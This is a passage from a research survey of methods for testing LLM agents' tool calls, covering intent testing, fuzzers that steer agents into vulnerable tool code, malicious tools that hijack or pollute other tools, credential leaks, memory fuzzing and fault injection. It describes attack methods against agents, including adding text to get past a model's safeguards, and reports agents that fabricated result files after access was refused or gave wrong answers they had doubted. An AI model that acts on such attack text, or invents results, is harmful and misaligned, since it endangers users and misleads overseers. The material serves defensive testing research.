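Even with a complete description, the model may misunderstand the user. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *INTENTEST*, test whether an agent's calls carry out what the user meant, a property they call intent integrity. Their example is a smart lock with a tool that grants access to guests. An agent running on GPT-4o-mini made three mistakes with it:

- A user asked for one hour of access for Tom the next morning. The agent entered 29 February 2022, a date that doesn't exist.
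- A user asked for access every week, which the lock can't provide. The agent granted permanent access.
- A user asked for access "tomorrow" without giving a time. The agent granted the whole day instead of asking.

Each mistake violates a different rule. The agent should carry out a valid request, reject an invalid one or warn about it, and ask for clarification if something essential is missing.

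IntenTest, their tester, uses these rules to divide up the possible values of every argument. Let D(p, c) be the values of argument p in category c, where c is valid, invalid or underspecified. A language model splits each such region into classes that don't overlap:

D(p, c) = E₁ ∪ E₂ ∪ … ∪ Eₘ

Each class is one cell to test. A bill-payment tool with five arguments had 25 cells. Five of these were for the payment date: an ordinary date, 29 February in a leap year, a date written with slashes, 30 February, and no date.

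The cells provide a measure of test coverage that doesn't depend on code. Feng and colleagues applied it to ToolEmu, an existing set of agent tests. ToolEmu's test for this payment tool covered 10% of the valid cells, 80% of the underspecified cells and none of the invalid ones. Even a high figure would only mean that the tests cover the classes a model generated.

For each cell, a model writes a plain request, and IntenTest then rewrites it so that the agent is more likely to fail. A model checks that every new version still has the original meaning. Running an agent is slow, so a much smaller model, phi4-mini, ranks the versions first. If I is the intended action, split into the word fragments I₁, I₂ and so on, then the score of a rewritten request u′ is

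score(u′) = Σᵢ log P(Iᵢ | u′, I₁, …, Iᵢ₋₁)

The score is the log of the probability that the small model assigns to the right action given the request. IntenTest tries requests with low scores first, because a low score means that the intention is hard to recover. It also stores rewriting strategies that have worked, such as hesitating between two options, and retrieves three that suit the argument's type and category.

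Feng and colleagues tested 80 tool functions with 233 arguments, in finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. Their main measure is the share of cells in which the tester provokes at least one error within a fixed number of queries to the agent, five in the comparison. Across three target models, IntenTest scored between 45.5% and 85.4%. In all 45 comparisons, it scored higher, by 0.7 to 19.5 percentage points, than a simpler tester that only reflects on each failed attempt and tries again.

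| Version | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection only | 55.6% | 56.7% | 58.4% |
| With ranking by the small model | 60.8% | 61.2% | 59.9% |
| With strategy memory | 58.3% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Complete IntenTest | 63.5% | 62.4% | 64.3% |

Reflection alone already broke more than half of the cells, so the ranking and the memory are refinements.

These percentages don't measure how often users would meet errors, because IntenTest instructs its rewriting model to confuse the agent and counts the worst of several attempts. The rewritten requests only have to be clear enough that a person could work out the meaning after careful reasoning. Feng and colleagues show that these requests are about as predictable to a language model as ordinary ones, and far more predictable than the texts attackers use to defeat a model's safety training. This makes the requests plausible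 as English, but doesn't show how often people write them.

Some of the expected results are also debatable. The payment tool's partition treats a date written as 06/15/2025 as invalid, so the expected result is that the agent rejects it or warns the user. Most users would rather have the agent convert the date and pay the bill.

Feng and colleagues also tested rewritten requests by hand on two existing agents. A user asked Proxy, a commercial email assistant, to reply to Sarah with confidential financial projections. Proxy instead wrote a new email and sent it to an address it had made up. Automating this test requires a record of the agent's calls, which many commercial products don't expose.

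### Steering a request towards dangerous code

An attacker who can only send messages to an agent may still reach the code behind its tools. In *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for taint-style vulnerabilities, in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation (a "sink") without adequate checks. One agent they tested had a document-search tool that ran part of its argument as Python code if the argument contained the label `source_doc`. To exploit this, a request has to fit that tool better than two similar ones and contain the label.

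Their fuzzer, AgentFuzz, starts from the sinks and traces the code backwards to find which functions lead to each one. Developers usually name functions after what they do, so a model can read the names along the way and write a request that should trigger them. AgentFuzz runs the request and gives it a score,

F = 0.5·S + 0.5·D − P

where S is a model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the intended ones. D is 1/x, where x is the distance in the code from the nearest point the run reached to the sink. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz picks the same request or the same path. Since D normally can't exceed 1, the rating of meaning dominates. This makes sense for agents, because their code often decides only at run time which function to call, and then the distance can't be calculated.

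AgentFuzz then mutates the best request. If the agent chose the wrong tool, a model rewrites the task. If the agent chose the right tool but a condition in the code kept execution from reaching the sink, a constraint solver calculates an argument that satisfies the condition, and AgentFuzz inserts it into the matching part of the request. AgentFuzz reports a finding only if a harmless test payload reaches the sink.

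Liu and colleagues ran AgentFuzz on 20 popular open-source agents, whose code calls sinks in 828 places. It reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 of the agents, all of them real. The researchers could exploit all 34 by replacing the harmless payloads with malicious ones, although 14 required extra text to get past the model's built-in safeguards or the developer's instructions. Several developers had relied on such instructions where a check in the code would have been safer.

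The reported recall of 97% is less reliable, because it is based on 35 vulnerabilities, almost all of which AgentFuzz itself found. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of 83 sink calls that AgentFuzz had classified as safe, and one was vulnerable. At that rate, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten vulnerabilities in total and its recall would be nearer 80%, though an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.

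*VIPER-MCP* applies a similar design to MCP servers. Its code analysis links each suspicious path to the tool an agent would have to call, and a model then writes requests in four styles, for example as a diagnosis or as a step in a workflow. It scores separately whether the agent called the right tool and how far the hostile value got, so the next rewrite of the request can fix one without spoiling the other. In a scan of 39,884 repositories, it confirmed 106 previously unknown vulnerabilities by producing an observable effect through an agent.

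The main obstacle was that agents clean up the arguments they pass to tools. In one case, the hostile value was an oddly punctuated file path for a version-control tool. The agent kept replacing or escaping the odd characters, which made the path harmless. It passed the path unchanged only after several more rewrites of the request, and the whole attack took eight rounds.

On a test set of 130 servers with vulnerabilities and 130 without, the fuzzer raised no false alarms and missed ten vulnerable servers, or 7.7%. However, the fuzzer itself had found 67 of the vulnerable servers earlier. The ten misses involved types of flaw it doesn't test for, so they were presumably all among the other 63, where the miss rate would then be about 16%.

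The results depend heavily on which model writes and scores the requests. With GPT-5.4-mini in that role, the fuzzer triggered vulnerabilities in 83 to 88 of the 130 servers, depending on the agent's model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it triggered them in at most two, because the model refused to write such requests. A tester could easily mistake this low count for evidence that the servers are safe. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the agent and GPT-5.4-mini wrote the requests, the fuzzer still succeeded on 83 servers, so Haiku's reluctance to write attacks did little to stop it from carrying them out.

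### Direct calls and requests compared

A request that triggers a bug proves that at least one agent can reach it, but a failed search is much weaker evidence that no agent can, because another wording or another model might succeed. The servers that the agent stage of *VIPER-MCP* left unconfirmed in the comparison by Ananto and colleagues may therefore still contain real bugs. Leaving a bug in a tool would be unwise even if the current agent cleans up the tool's input.

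Testing through realistic user requests is slower than calling tools directly. Feng and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents took between 4.9 and 26 seconds per action. At its median speed, ToFu makes roughly 200 to 1,100 direct calls in that time. AgentFuzz needed about two hours of computing for each vulnerability it found, and up to $6.90 in model fees per agent at January 2025 prices. *VIPER-MCP* averaged 15 minutes per server, nearly all of it spent running models. ToFu spends a minute on each tool, so a large server can take about as long, but it tries thousands of inputs per minute. The eight-round attack above involved about 32 requests.

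False alarms depend more on the oracle than on whether an agent is involved. AgentFuzz and VIPER-MCP run the agent and had no false alarms in their own tests, because they require evidence from the sink. About 20% of the candidates that ToFu found with direct calls were false. ToolFuzz had a false-alarm rate of 46% for wrong answers, where it had to compare the agent's reply with a model's guess. An agent that picks the wrong month or orders the wrong part never reaches a sink, so testers looking for such mistakes have to accept a weaker oracle or prepare the right answers in advance.

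The two approaches work well together. ToolFuzz already uses direct calls, which take little compute, to find an argument that breaks the tool, and brings in the agent only to check whether a plausible request leads to that argument. But harm that takes more than one step is hard to find with either approach. In the vulnerability found in Liu and colleagues' sample, for example, the agent stored the hostile text during one message and ran it only during the next.

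## Testing chains of tool calls

A chain of tool calls can do harm even if each call is reasonable, because one tool's output may be dangerous as another's input. Wu and colleagues call the resulting flaws multi-tool vulnerabilities. Their fuzzer, ChainFuzzer, searches for them by identifying which tools can pass data to which others.

### Search, download, write, execute

In Wu and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent makes four calls:

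| Call | Judged alone | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for a patch | An ordinary search | The address of a file |
| Download the file | Fetches a public file, as intended | The text of a script |
| Write the text to disk | Saves a file inside the workspace | A script in the workspace |
| Execute the script | Runs a local file, as intended | Whatever the script does |

If a stranger wrote the script, they can now run code on the machine. A tester who calls each tool directly could easily miss this, because all four tools work as described. To catch this failure, an oracle has to track the text across calls and apply a rule such as "nothing from the open web may run as a program without the user's approval".

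### How data passes between tools

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dependency. In a direct dependency, a later call uses a value from an earlier reply, for example, when the download tool receives an address that the search tool returned. The model copies the value, so it usually appears twice in the trace.

In an indirect dependency, one tool stores something in a carrier, such as a file, a database record or a cache, and another tool reads it later. The last two calls in the example are linked this way. The execution call may contain only a harmless-looking file path, so checking its arguments for hostile text would find nothing. The tester has to know which call wrote the file and where the text came from. Many unrelated steps may also separate the two calls.

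### Why a tester can't try every sequence

Suppose an agent has n tools and makes k calls. Each of the k positions can hold any of the n tools, so the number of possible sequences is

n × n × … × n = nᵏ

The applications that Wu and colleagues tested had about 50 tools each on average. Fifty tools allow 2,500 sequences of two calls, 125,000 of three and 6.25 million of four. ChainFuzzer made about 11,800 tool calls per application in 3.4 hours. At that rate, running every four-call sequence once would take about 300 days for one application. This assumes only one choice of arguments per call. With v choices per call, n tools allow (nv)ᵏ sequences of k calls.

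Most of these sequences make no sense, and a tester can exclude them by working backwards from the sinks. If s tools contain a sink, and each tool has on average d others that could plausibly supply its input, the number of chains of length k is about

s × dᵏ⁻¹

About ten of the 50 tools in a typical application contained a sink that the tool's input could reach. If each tool had two plausible suppliers, there would be 10 × 2³ = 80 chains of four calls. The number still grows exponentially with length, but the base is two instead of 50. After a further plausibility check, ChainFuzzer kept an average of 119 chains per application.

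*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) narrows the search by role. Its framework, MCP-SEC, uses tool descriptions to identify tools that can bring in outside content, collect private data or send data out, and then runs the tools to confirm their roles. With ten tools in each role, there are 1,000 possible chains that use one tool from each role in that order. Both ways of pruning can discard a real chain, for instance if a description omits a side effect.

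### How ChainFuzzer works

ChainFuzzer first searches the tools' source code for functions that run commands or code, make network requests, query databases or fill in templates. It traces each function's argument backwards and keeps the tool only if the caller's input can influence that argument. This excludes tools that always run the same command. *VIPER-MCP* traces similar paths, but within a single tool.

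ChainFuzzer then looks for tools that can supply data to other tools. It links two tools directly if a field in one tool's reply matches an argument of the other, and indirectly if one can write to a file or database that the other can read. These rules link too many tools. For example, they would link a tool that summarises documents to one that creates a database index, because both handle text. A language model therefore discards chains that no realistic task would need.

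Next, ChainFuzzer has to get the agent to follow the chain. A model writes a request that lists the steps in order, and ChainFuzzer runs the agent on it and compares the trace with the intended chain. If the agent tries to execute a file it never saved, for example, ChainFuzzer identifies the missing step, and a model adds an instruction to save the file first, changing the rest of the request as little as possible. Other runs fail because the agent fills in a wrong argument, stops to ask for approval or chooses a different tool. ChainFuzzer repeats the repair until the agent completes the chain five times in a row or the budget runs out.

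Finally, ChainFuzzer puts a hostile test value into the user's request or into content that a tool reads, and checks the effect at the sink. For a network request, the test value must have influenced the destination, which must be an internal address or another designated target. The model may refuse a suspicious step, and this can hide a weakness in the tools.

### What ChainFuzzer found

Wu and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agent applications, with GPT-5.1 as the agents' model.

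| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools | 998 |
| Tools with a sink their input can reach | 199 |
| Candidate chains | 2,388 |
| Chains with a stable request | 2,213 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 365, in 19 applications |
| Vulnerabilities that need several tools | 302 |

The ChainFuzzer paper sampled ten of the chains its tool found in each application and compared every link with the code. Of the 740 links, 714 were real (96.49%), and 183 of the 200 chains (91.50%) were correct, meaning all their links were real. These figures measure precision, so they don't show how many real chains ChainFuzzer missed.

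On the same 200 chains, repairing the requests raised the share of runs in which the agent completed the intended chain from 27.05% to 95.45%. The original requests already listed the tools in order, so the agent often departed from explicit instructions. Without the repair step, ChainFuzzer confirmed only 96 vulnerabilities.

A request that spells out every step proves that a chain is possible, but not that ordinary users would trigger it. This matters less for the 225 vulnerabilities that ChainFuzzer triggered through the user's request, since a malicious user can write whatever works. Those are serious on a shared cloud service, but much less so on a laptop whose owner could run the same command anyway. ChainFuzzer triggered the other 140 through outside content, such as web pages, and these threaten honest users too. Their risk depends heavily on how likely an ordinary request is to lead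 to the chain, which the study doesn't measure.

Wu and colleagues probably overstate their case when they conclude that testing single tools would miss most of the risk. They base this on the 83% of vulnerabilities that need several tools, but a direct-call fuzzer might find some of these 302 by sending hostile arguments to the last tool alone. The 365 vulnerabilities also involve at most 199 sink tools, so some of them share a tool and perhaps a fix. The tester does need the chain when an execution tool runs a saved script as intended, because a direct-call fuzzer would not flag that behavior.

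The trace also helps the developer decide where to put a check. Wu and colleagues recommend limiting what a dangerous tool accepts, for example to a list of approved web hosts. They also suggest labelling data with its origin, so the orchestrator can reject a call that would run text from the web as a database query.

### A malicious tool among honest ones

ChainFuzzer looks for hostile data passing through benign tools. *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies a malicious tool that gets the agent to call it just before or after a benign one. The malicious tool can then collect data that the benign tool handles ("harvesting") or alter that tool's input or output ("polluting"). In one run, a malicious tool replaced the stock symbol for Netflix with Nike's. The price tool then looked up the wrong company, which could lead a trading agent to place a wrong order.

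Their tester, Chord, has three parts. The Hijacker generates a malicious helper for the target tool, gives an agent tasks that need the target tool, and checks whether the agent also calls the helper. The Harvester then tests whether the helper receives private data from the task, and the Polluter tests whether it can corrupt the result. Each part runs five rounds with the helper before the target tool and five with it after.

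Li, Cui and colleagues ran Chord on 66 tools from LangChain and a similar software kit, LlamaIndex. Hijacking succeeded against 50 of them, harvesting against 48 and polluting against 45. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of five rounds. An attack that works only 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten rounds, so these counts show that the attacks are possible but not how reliable they are. Hijacking was often reliable, however, succeeding in all five rounds against more than half of the affected LangChain tools when the helper was placed first.

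An affected tool need not contain a bug, because the weakness lies in how agents choose tools from their descriptions. Ananto and colleagues also point out that Chord's oracle is specific to cross-tool attacks, so a clean result doesn't rule out other flaws in a tool. A more capable model may not be safer. With the helper first, hijacking succeeded in 75.2% of attempts on GPT-4o but in 25.9% on the smaller Llama-4-Scout, which often got the dependencies between the tools wrong. Both models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

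### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also carry a secret from one tool to another while doing a legitimate task as instructed. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that moves a project to a new folder. The agent copies the configuration files along with everything else, and the passwords in them end up outside the restricted area.

To detect such leaks, they planted fake credentials in the test environment and searched the arguments of later calls for them. This extends the marker method of *MCP-SandboxScan* from one tool's output to a whole chain of calls. The order of events matters because a leak requires the agent to read the credential before writing it elsewhere.

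In some tasks, the user tells the agent to copy everything, so it can't comply without including credentials. Li, Sun and colleagues therefore based their main measure on tasks such as writing a summary or report, where the agent could leave credentials out. Across five models, the agent violated the policy in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs. The tasks deliberately exposed the agent to secrets, so everyday rates may be much lower. The measure also counts a few indirect warning signs, such as an increase in privileges after reading a secret, which don't prove a leak. However, exact text matching would miss a credential that the agent had encoded.

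The data's route mattered more than the choice of model. For GPT-5.4, propagation rates ranged from 0% to 74.4% across route types, and leaks were concentrated in tasks that moved data out of a web browser. A tester who samples only a few types of chain could therefore measure a rate that is far too low or too high. Detailed instructions to the agent reduced violations to 0.3% in the best case, but their effect varied between models.

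### Testing what earlier calls left behind

The agent's long-term memory can also be the carrier between two calls. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents U-Fuzz, a fuzzer for this case. U-Fuzz starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the memory an agent has built up through normal use. It makes two separate copies of the checkpoint, changes either the question or the stored memory in one of them, and compares the results.

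The oracle is the expected relation between the two results. If U-Fuzz only rewords "Where does Emma live?", the agent should give the same answer. If U-Fuzz adds a new address for Emma, the agent should use it, and if U-Fuzz deletes the address, the agent should stop using it. An unrelated change should not change the result.

Meng and colleagues ran U-Fuzz and several alternatives on four memory systems, with 8,000 executions for each method. The table gives the average number of distinct failures over three trials on one of their two benchmarks.

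| Memory system | Random changes | Guided by coverage alone | U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 | 27.7 | 45.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 | 31.3 | 73.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 | 30.3 | 62.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 | 30.0 | 53.7 |

U-Fuzz achieved nearly the same coverage (the share of memory entries that the agent retrieved at least once) as the coverage-guided method, but it found 1.6 to 2.3 times as many failures. Retrieving an entry once evidently does little to test how the agent uses it. However, some of these failures might never affect a user, because U-Fuzz counts an outdated record ranked above the current one as a failure even if the agent's final answer is correct.

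Stateful fuzzing is less developed for tools in general. Ananto and colleagues leave it to future work and call the search for useful call sequences an open problem. Suitable test environments do exist, including *ComplexMCP* (2026), an agent benchmark with more than 150 interdependent tools. Its stateful servers keep data such as chat and trade histories throughout a run.

Testers of stateful systems also have to control the state in which each run starts. Li, Sun and colleagues reset the workspace before every task, and U-Fuzz replays the earlier interactions if it can't copy the memory. To reproduce a failure that depends on stored data, a tester needs the trace as well as the files, records and memory that existed when the run began.

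## Feeding the agent broken tool replies

An agent can make a correct call and still get a faulty reply. The price tool in the pump example might time out, return last year's price or leave out the currency. To see how the agent handles these faults, a tester leaves its calls unchanged and alters the replies.

### Loud and silent faults

| Fault | What comes back from `get_quote` | Loud or silent |
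|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing before the time limit | Loud |
| Rate limit | A refusal because of too many requests | Loud |
| Error message | "Supplier database unavailable" | Loud |
| Malformed structure | The amount under an unexpected field name | Loud if the orchestrator checks the format, otherwise silent |
| Partial data | 9,000 without a currency | Usually silent |
| Stale data | Last year's price of 7,500 US dollars | Silent |
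| Plausible but wrong data | 900 US dollars | Silent |

A loud fault includes a sign that something went wrong, such as an error code. A silent fault looks like a normal reply, so the agent first has to notice that something is wrong, for example because $900 seems too cheap for the pump.

Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault clears by itself, so repeating the call works. A permanent fault recurs on every call until someone repairs the tool, so the agent has to find another tool or stop and tell the user. An intermittent fault comes and goes.

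### Injecting a fault with a proxy

Testers usually inject these faults with a proxy, a program that passes messages between the agent and its tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one called MCP-Injector. It acts as a server to the agent and as a client to the real server, so neither needs any changes. For each call, it reads the tool's name and arguments, decides whether to inject a fault, acts on that decision and logs it. The same random seed and the same calls produce the same faults.

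To corrupt a value, the MCP-Injector proxy forwards the call to the real tool, waits for the reply and alters it. To produce an error message or a hang, it doesn't forward the call, so the tool never runs. This difference matters for tools with side effects, because a payment can still go through when the proxy corrupts the reply, but not when it produces an error or a hang.

### Repetition, rewording and faults together

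Gupta's ReliabilityBench combines three sources of unreliability in one measure:

R(k, ε, λ) = E[passᵏ(task reworded at level ε) | faults at level λ]

Here passᵏ is the probability that all of k runs succeed, ε is how heavily the tester rewords the request, λ is how often tool calls fail, and E is the average over tasks. Repetition alone makes the measure much stricter, because an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs has a 66% chance of succeeding four times in a row.

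Gupta tested agents running on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now old, with 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each agent ran each task twice per setting. At λ = 0.2, the fault profile made about 17.5% of tool calls fail. Half of these faults were timeouts or temporary rate limits, and the rest returned partial, stale or differently structured data. Gupta reports that agents running on Gemini scored 96.9% without disturbances and 84.0% with rewording and faults combined.

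In a separate test with one type of fault at a time, agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful, and describes agents that abandoned the task instead of waiting and retrying. But each figure comes from 80 runs, so the gap between timeouts and rate limits is only four.

### Faults drawn from bug reports

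To get a more realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues collected 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and had GPT-4o classify the failures. In the resulting mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or invalid data, and 10% are delays or hangs. About 91% of all faults are permanent. They call the mix a stress profile because it reflects what people report, not how often tools fail in use, and people are more likely to report a fault that keeps coming back.

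The study ran 25 tasks three times each with two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in three agent frameworks. With faults, the average task-completion score, rated by another model, fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Yet the agents finished 88% to 97% of runs, depending on the model and framework, so a monitor that counts only crashes and timeouts would miss most of the damage.

The damage ranged from 19% for unit conversion to 97% for live data on computer games. In one unit-conversion run, the larger model did every conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for its choice of tools. Such runs make an agent look more fault-tolerant than it is, because answering from memory would fail on any task where the model doesn't already know the answer.

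Among the frameworks, agents built with LangChain lost the least, and those using a framework that plans several rounds of calls lost nearly one point more. But agents using the planning framework also ran into 8.6 faults per run on average, compared with 2.3 for LangChain, so the difference may come from the number of faults as well as from how each framework handles them.

### Which faults do the most harm

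*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) compares loud and silent faults. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks and injects the same prepared faults for every model. In 300 tasks, the agent can reach the goal by another route. In the other 100, an agent facing a permanent fault passes if it stops gracefully.

Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro 71%. The table shows their success rates with faults, under an ordinary prompt and under one that warns of tool failures and outlines ways to recover.

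| Fault | Claude | Claude, warned | Gemini | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient error | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
| Permanent error | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data once | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data every time | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the ordinary prompt, wrong data did by far the most harm. The warning helped considerably, but an agent in normal use may not get one. Across all nine models, agents given the warning recovered from about 81% of transient errors, 38% of permanent errors, 28% of one-off wrong replies and 18% of persistent wrong replies.

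Preliminary experiments with Iannillo's earlier fault injector, *ChaosLLM* (2026), had similar results. LangChain agents coped reasonably well with obvious failures, and with slow replies when time limits were generous, but slightly wrong replies often led them to give confident wrong answers.

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite order, with faulty tool replies doing more harm than unclear user requests. It tested 24 models on both. A language model wrote the faulty replies and unclear requests, following instructions tuned to lower a strong agent's performance as much as possible while leaving the task solvable. Accuracy fell by 20.8% on average. On one benchmark, GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.81 to 0.72 with unclear requests and to 0.61 with faulty replies. Execution failures were the most damaging tool fault.

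How long the faults last may explain much of this disagreement. An error that clears after one retry does little harm, whereas a lasting one cuts the agent off from information it needs. Even in ToolMaze, Gemini with the warning did about as well on one-off wrong data as on permanent errors. Wang and colleagues also required the task to remain solvable, which limits how misleading their false data could be. A claim that one type of fault is worse than another therefore means little unless the tester specifies how long each lasts.

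### Whether larger models cope better

Iannillo and colleagues claim that "scale does not purchase fault tolerance" for their two models. The larger model kept about the same share of its fault-free score as the smaller one. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 39 percentage points less to 37 points more, so the study would probably have missed even a sizeable advantage. The larger model finished 91.1% of the runs with faults, against 95.6% for the smaller one, but about half of this gap was also present in runs without faults. When the larger model finished, its answers scored higher. Both models come from one family and ran with a short context window, so the result is weak evidence about larger models in general.

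In ToolMaze, larger models recovered only slightly better than smaller ones. In a line fitted across six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with gains of 17.9 percentage points in fault-free completion and 4.9 points in recovery. The models came from several developers, so training differences may explain part of the pattern.

More capable models can also trust their tools more. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a model that learns from the links between items. They adopted its output almost entirely, and stronger models did so even more. Wang and colleagues found that models with extended reasoning were often no more robust than others, and sometimes built elaborate explanations for false data. A high score on tests without tool faults is therefore a poor guide to how an agent behaves when its tools return bad replies.

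### Why the scores can't be compared directly

| Tester | Faults | Can the agent still succeed? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliabilityBench | Mostly temporary errors and altered data | Usually, by retrying | Correct final state |
| MCP-Injector | Mostly permanent errors | Not always | A model's rating out of 10 |
| AgentNoiseBench | Written by a model to do damage | Yes, by design | Success rate |
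| ToolMaze | Prepared errors and wrong data | Yes, though sometimes only by stopping | Success rate |

MCP-Injector's 60% drop and ReliabilityBench's drop of about 13 percentage points don't show that the agents in ReliabilityBench were sturdier. A permanent fault can make a task impossible, so part of the 60% probably reflects tasks that no agent could have completed. MCP-Injector also injected about four faults per run, while ReliabilityBench set a failure rate per call. ToolMaze would pass an agent for stopping in cases where MCP-Injector's judge might rate it low for not finishing the task.

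Comparisons within one study are more reliable because the tasks, faults and scoring stay the same. Even then, an agent that makes more calls usually encounters more faults, as the planning framework did.

### Believing a wrong reply

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied silent faults more closely. They gave 14 models plausible but wrong replies from three tools and checked whether the error reached the final answer. They also identified tasks each model could do correctly without the tool.

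| Tool | Task | Agent used the wrong reply | Same, where the model was right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Factual questions | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another agent | Summaries of documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | Arithmetic | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The third column doesn't prove overreliance, because agents use tools to find out what they don't know. The results in the last column are harder to excuse. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, a fact that doesn't change, yet several switched to Albert II after reading false search results. Trusting a search result over memory is often sensible for facts that do change, such as who is chancellor of Germany. But in 12.6% of cases, agents even adopted answers that had nothing to do with the question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor.

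Newer and larger models also adopted plausible wrong search results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so about half the time. On questions they answered correctly without searching, they abandoned the right answer in 33% to 40% of cases.

Some agents questioned the tool's reply in their reasoning, and even wrote down the correct answer, but then gave the user the wrong one without a warning. A tester who reads only final answers would conclude that these agents had noticed nothing. Telling the agents to verify replies reduced the problem for all three tools and largely preserved accuracy when the replies were correct.

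*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive misleading tool replies with an agent that receives no evidence from tools. Persistently misleading replies can leave an agent worse off than having no tool evidence, so a developer may do better to disable a tool than to keep it running with bad data.

### How the error reaches the model

An orchestrator normally puts an error into the conversation as a tool result. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, keeping the error the same and varying how the model received it. The right response was to repeat the call after a temporary error, change it if the error named a correction, and stop if the agent couldn't fix the problem.

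In the first experiment, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When Woo and colleagues deleted the failed call and put the error in a note in the user's message instead, those five models almost always acted correctly on errors they could recover from. However, the deletion could also stop a model from giving up when it should. After an error that it couldn't fix, Llama-3.3-70B responded as follows:

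| What the model received | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| The error as an ordinary tool result | 95% |
| A note with advice, and no record of the failed call | 2% |
| The failed call, followed by the same note in a new user message | 100% |

For models outside the Llama family, the last two versions did about equally well on average. Woo and colleagues built the last one into the software that runs the model. On ToolMaze's loud errors, it raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The software inferred the type of each error from its wording and gave the right advice for only 29.8% of these errors. When the client was given the exact type of each fault, the success rate rose by another 17 to 19 points. Tool developers can probably help agents recover, then, by labelling each error as temporary, correctable or final.

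The note also made a coding agent more honest about being blocked. In a small test where a data service refused access, the agent with the note reported the refusal in all 12 runs. Without the note, it reported the refusal in 67% of runs with one model and 50% with the other. It wrote a result file anyway in 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, with data it must have made up.

Silent faults need a different remedy because there is no error message to pass to the agent. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) attaches a message to a suspicious reply that explains what is wrong with it and which tools could help. Woo and colleagues report that this raised the success rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1% on 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults.

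### A payment whose confirmation is lost

Advice to retry can be dangerous if the tool has side effects. Suppose the purchasing agent has to pay an invoice for $9,000:

1. The agent calls the payment tool with the invoice number and the amount.
2. The payment service transfers $9,000.
3. The connection fails before the confirmation reaches the orchestrator.
4. After 30 seconds, the orchestrator returns a timeout to the agent.
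5. The agent repeats the call with the same arguments.
6. The service treats this as a new payment and transfers another $9,000.
7. The confirmation arrives, and the agent reports that it has paid the invoice.

The trace shows one failed call and one successful call. It would look the same if the first request had never reached the service, in which case the retry would have been correct. The agent can't tell from the timeout whether the first request arrived. If it assumes the first payment went through and doesn't retry, the supplier may never get the money. The tester's oracle therefore has to count transfers in the payment service's records.

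The tester also has to inject the fault after the tool has acted, so the proxy must forward the call, let the payment complete and then discard the confirmation. MCP-Injector's hang and ReliabilityBench's timeout both replace the call, so the tool never acts and a retry can't duplicate anything. An agent that handles both faults correctly could still pay twice in production if it retries after a lost confirmation.

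Woo and colleagues recommend limiting retry advice to calls that only read data or are known to be safe to repeat. For other calls, the client should first check whether the earlier attempt worked. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper around tools that checks for the intended effect and retries according to the type of failure.

### What an idempotency key can and can't do

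An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Payments aren't normally idempotent, but a service can make them so with an idempotency key, a unique identifier for each intended payment. The orchestrator creates the key before the first attempt and sends it with every attempt. The service stores the key when it pays and doesn't pay again if it receives the same key.

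This works only if the retry uses the same key. If the model generates a new one, the service processes the retry as a new payment. A key based only on the arguments would block a second, legitimate payment of the same amount to the same supplier. The orchestrator is therefore a better place than the model to create and store keys.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such protections with crashes, lost confirmations and other faults. The test system posted alerts, updated support tickets and changed the status of cases. It replayed actions that two models had proposed earlier, so the results concern the software around the model. These are the results on Linux when the confirmation was lost or delayed:

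| Set-up | Runs with a repeated action | Runs that left the outcome unclear |
|---|---|---|
| No protection against repeats | 66 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Keys and a record of started actions | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Same, plus a check with the target system | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

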